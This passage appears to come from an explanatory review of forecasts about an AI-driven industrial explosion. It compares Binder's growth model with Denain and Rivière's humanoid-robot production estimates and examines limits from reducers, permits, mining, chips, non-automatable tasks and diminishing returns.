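The present economy could not grow this fast at first because it makes too few of the goods that factories need. Machinery accounts for about 1 percent of American output but 17 percent of the mix of output that allows the fastest growth. Every industry also needs electricity, which is slow to expand. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, electricity output takes about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years.

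The assumption of no new technology makes a growth forecast cautious, but it also removes most of the commercialization delay. Every product in the 2017 tables was already on sale, so the calculation includes no time for finding a process that works, waiting for a fatigue test or financing a first-of-a-kind plant. Every new factory is assumed to perform like the average existing one from its first day, unlike many of the pioneer plants RAND studied.

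Robots and the AI that runs them are the exception, because they do not yet exist in the form Binder's estimate requires. Binder assumes that developers have finished both and that a robot body costs $30,000, although the series puts the current price in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. The estimate covers how fast companies could increase production of known products, not how soon a new battery or alloy could reach the market.

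### Humanoid robots with human managers

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers stay in charge, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots. In their scenario, robots suddenly become useful for most manual work and demand jumps at the end of 2027. If output then grew as it did after past demand shocks, the world would be making 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their estimate based on factories and parts is lower, with 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, because companies would spend much of 2028 building plants.

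The scarcest part is the reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for turning force. In this estimate, a basic humanoid needs six reducers of one type and four of another. Manufacturers make about 3 million of the first type and 2 million of the second a year, so the entire supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Existing plans should roughly quadruple output by 2030, and a demand shock might raise it 10- to 30-fold, because reducers need far less precision than chips. However, robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers.

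Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Counts since then vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026 that range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's total above 40,000. That total is hard to reconcile with Morgan Stanley's June forecast of 50,000 for China in all of 2026, reported in *China’s robot rush* (Chen, 2026).

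Even one of the lower counts of humanoid robots, 22,000, was nearly four times the figure for a year earlier, which is consistent with doubling about every six months. But Denain and Rivière think most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, so this growth is weak evidence of how fast companies could supply useful robots to factories.

Binder compares the two forecasts and finds them broadly similar. In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation. If production doubled every year, Denain and Rivière's clearly achievable case would give about 4 to 9 million robots four years after the shock, and their plausible case 14 to 29 million. Binder's figure therefore falls within the range of the more optimistic case.

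### Permits, mines and chips

In the third part of the series, Binder sets regulatory time to zero, cuts construction times to the fastest demonstrated, and lets factories use cheaper equipment and older methods that need less capital. Output then doubles in four to eight months. Some physical waits remain, such as two weeks for precast concrete to cure and 30 to 60 days for the cell cultures that produce some drugs. Binder also counts the slow rise in the share of usable chips at a new factory as a physical limit, but much of that time is spent finding faults, which depends on know-how.

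The one-year estimate depends much less on quick permits. With plants running around the clock, lengthening the average wait for buildings from six months to two years raises the doubling time only from about 13 months to 17, because buildings make up only about half of the capital. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an introduction to an interview with Binder, says that output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. If regulation does no more than slow construction, this is only slightly optimistic.

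A company waiting for a permit has usually bought little steel or concrete, so the wait ties up few resources. Owners who know what they will need can apply years ahead, so the wait delays the first factories but not later ones. But applications would double about as often as factories did, so an office that could process only today's number would limit growth even if each review was very short.

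Binder accepts that regulation would slow deployment but doubts that rules could prevent it, because builders could move to a more permissive state or country. Binder also considers a few years of slow adoption negligible compared with the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive. But the first doubling in Binder's model takes about that long, so a delay of a few years would greatly affect when products became plentiful.

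Mines may take longer to set up than factories. One reader of Forethought's post estimated that it usually takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a feasible project, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. Forethought replied that its calculation already counts the resources that mining uses, and that past shortages led people to find new sources and substitutes. Binder notes that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large cost increases would slow growth only a little. These replies address the cost of mining better than the time it takes. Companies could begin with deposits they have already explored, but spending more does not necessarily make a new deposit ready sooner.

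A similar objection is that chip factories are complex and have long lead times. In a discussion of the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so companies could compensate by expanding the chip industry more. Binder had not studied the point in detail, and accepted that growth could be considerably slower if AI workers needed 1,000 times as much computing as assumed.

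### Tasks that resist automation

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. That is 4.3 doublings, and Binder expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. But if only a tenth of the workforce could learn the remaining task, output could only double. This limit would last longer if the law reserved the task for people, as it might for safety inspections.

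Jones and Tonetti model automation in the American economy over the past 70 years. They treat every task as essential, so total production stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. Binder's example also has a ceiling on production, which rises as AI learns more tasks. The remaining disagreement is about how high the ceiling is and whether AI can raise it before the economy reaches it.

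FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises earlier models, including one by Davidson, for assuming that returns to capital never diminish. If they diminish even slightly, growth eventually slows, but this could take a long time. Suppose the number of machines initially doubles in a year, and each doubling raises output by 93 percent instead of 100. After ten doublings, the next would take about 1.4 years. If each doubling raised output by only 74 percent, that next doubling would take four years.
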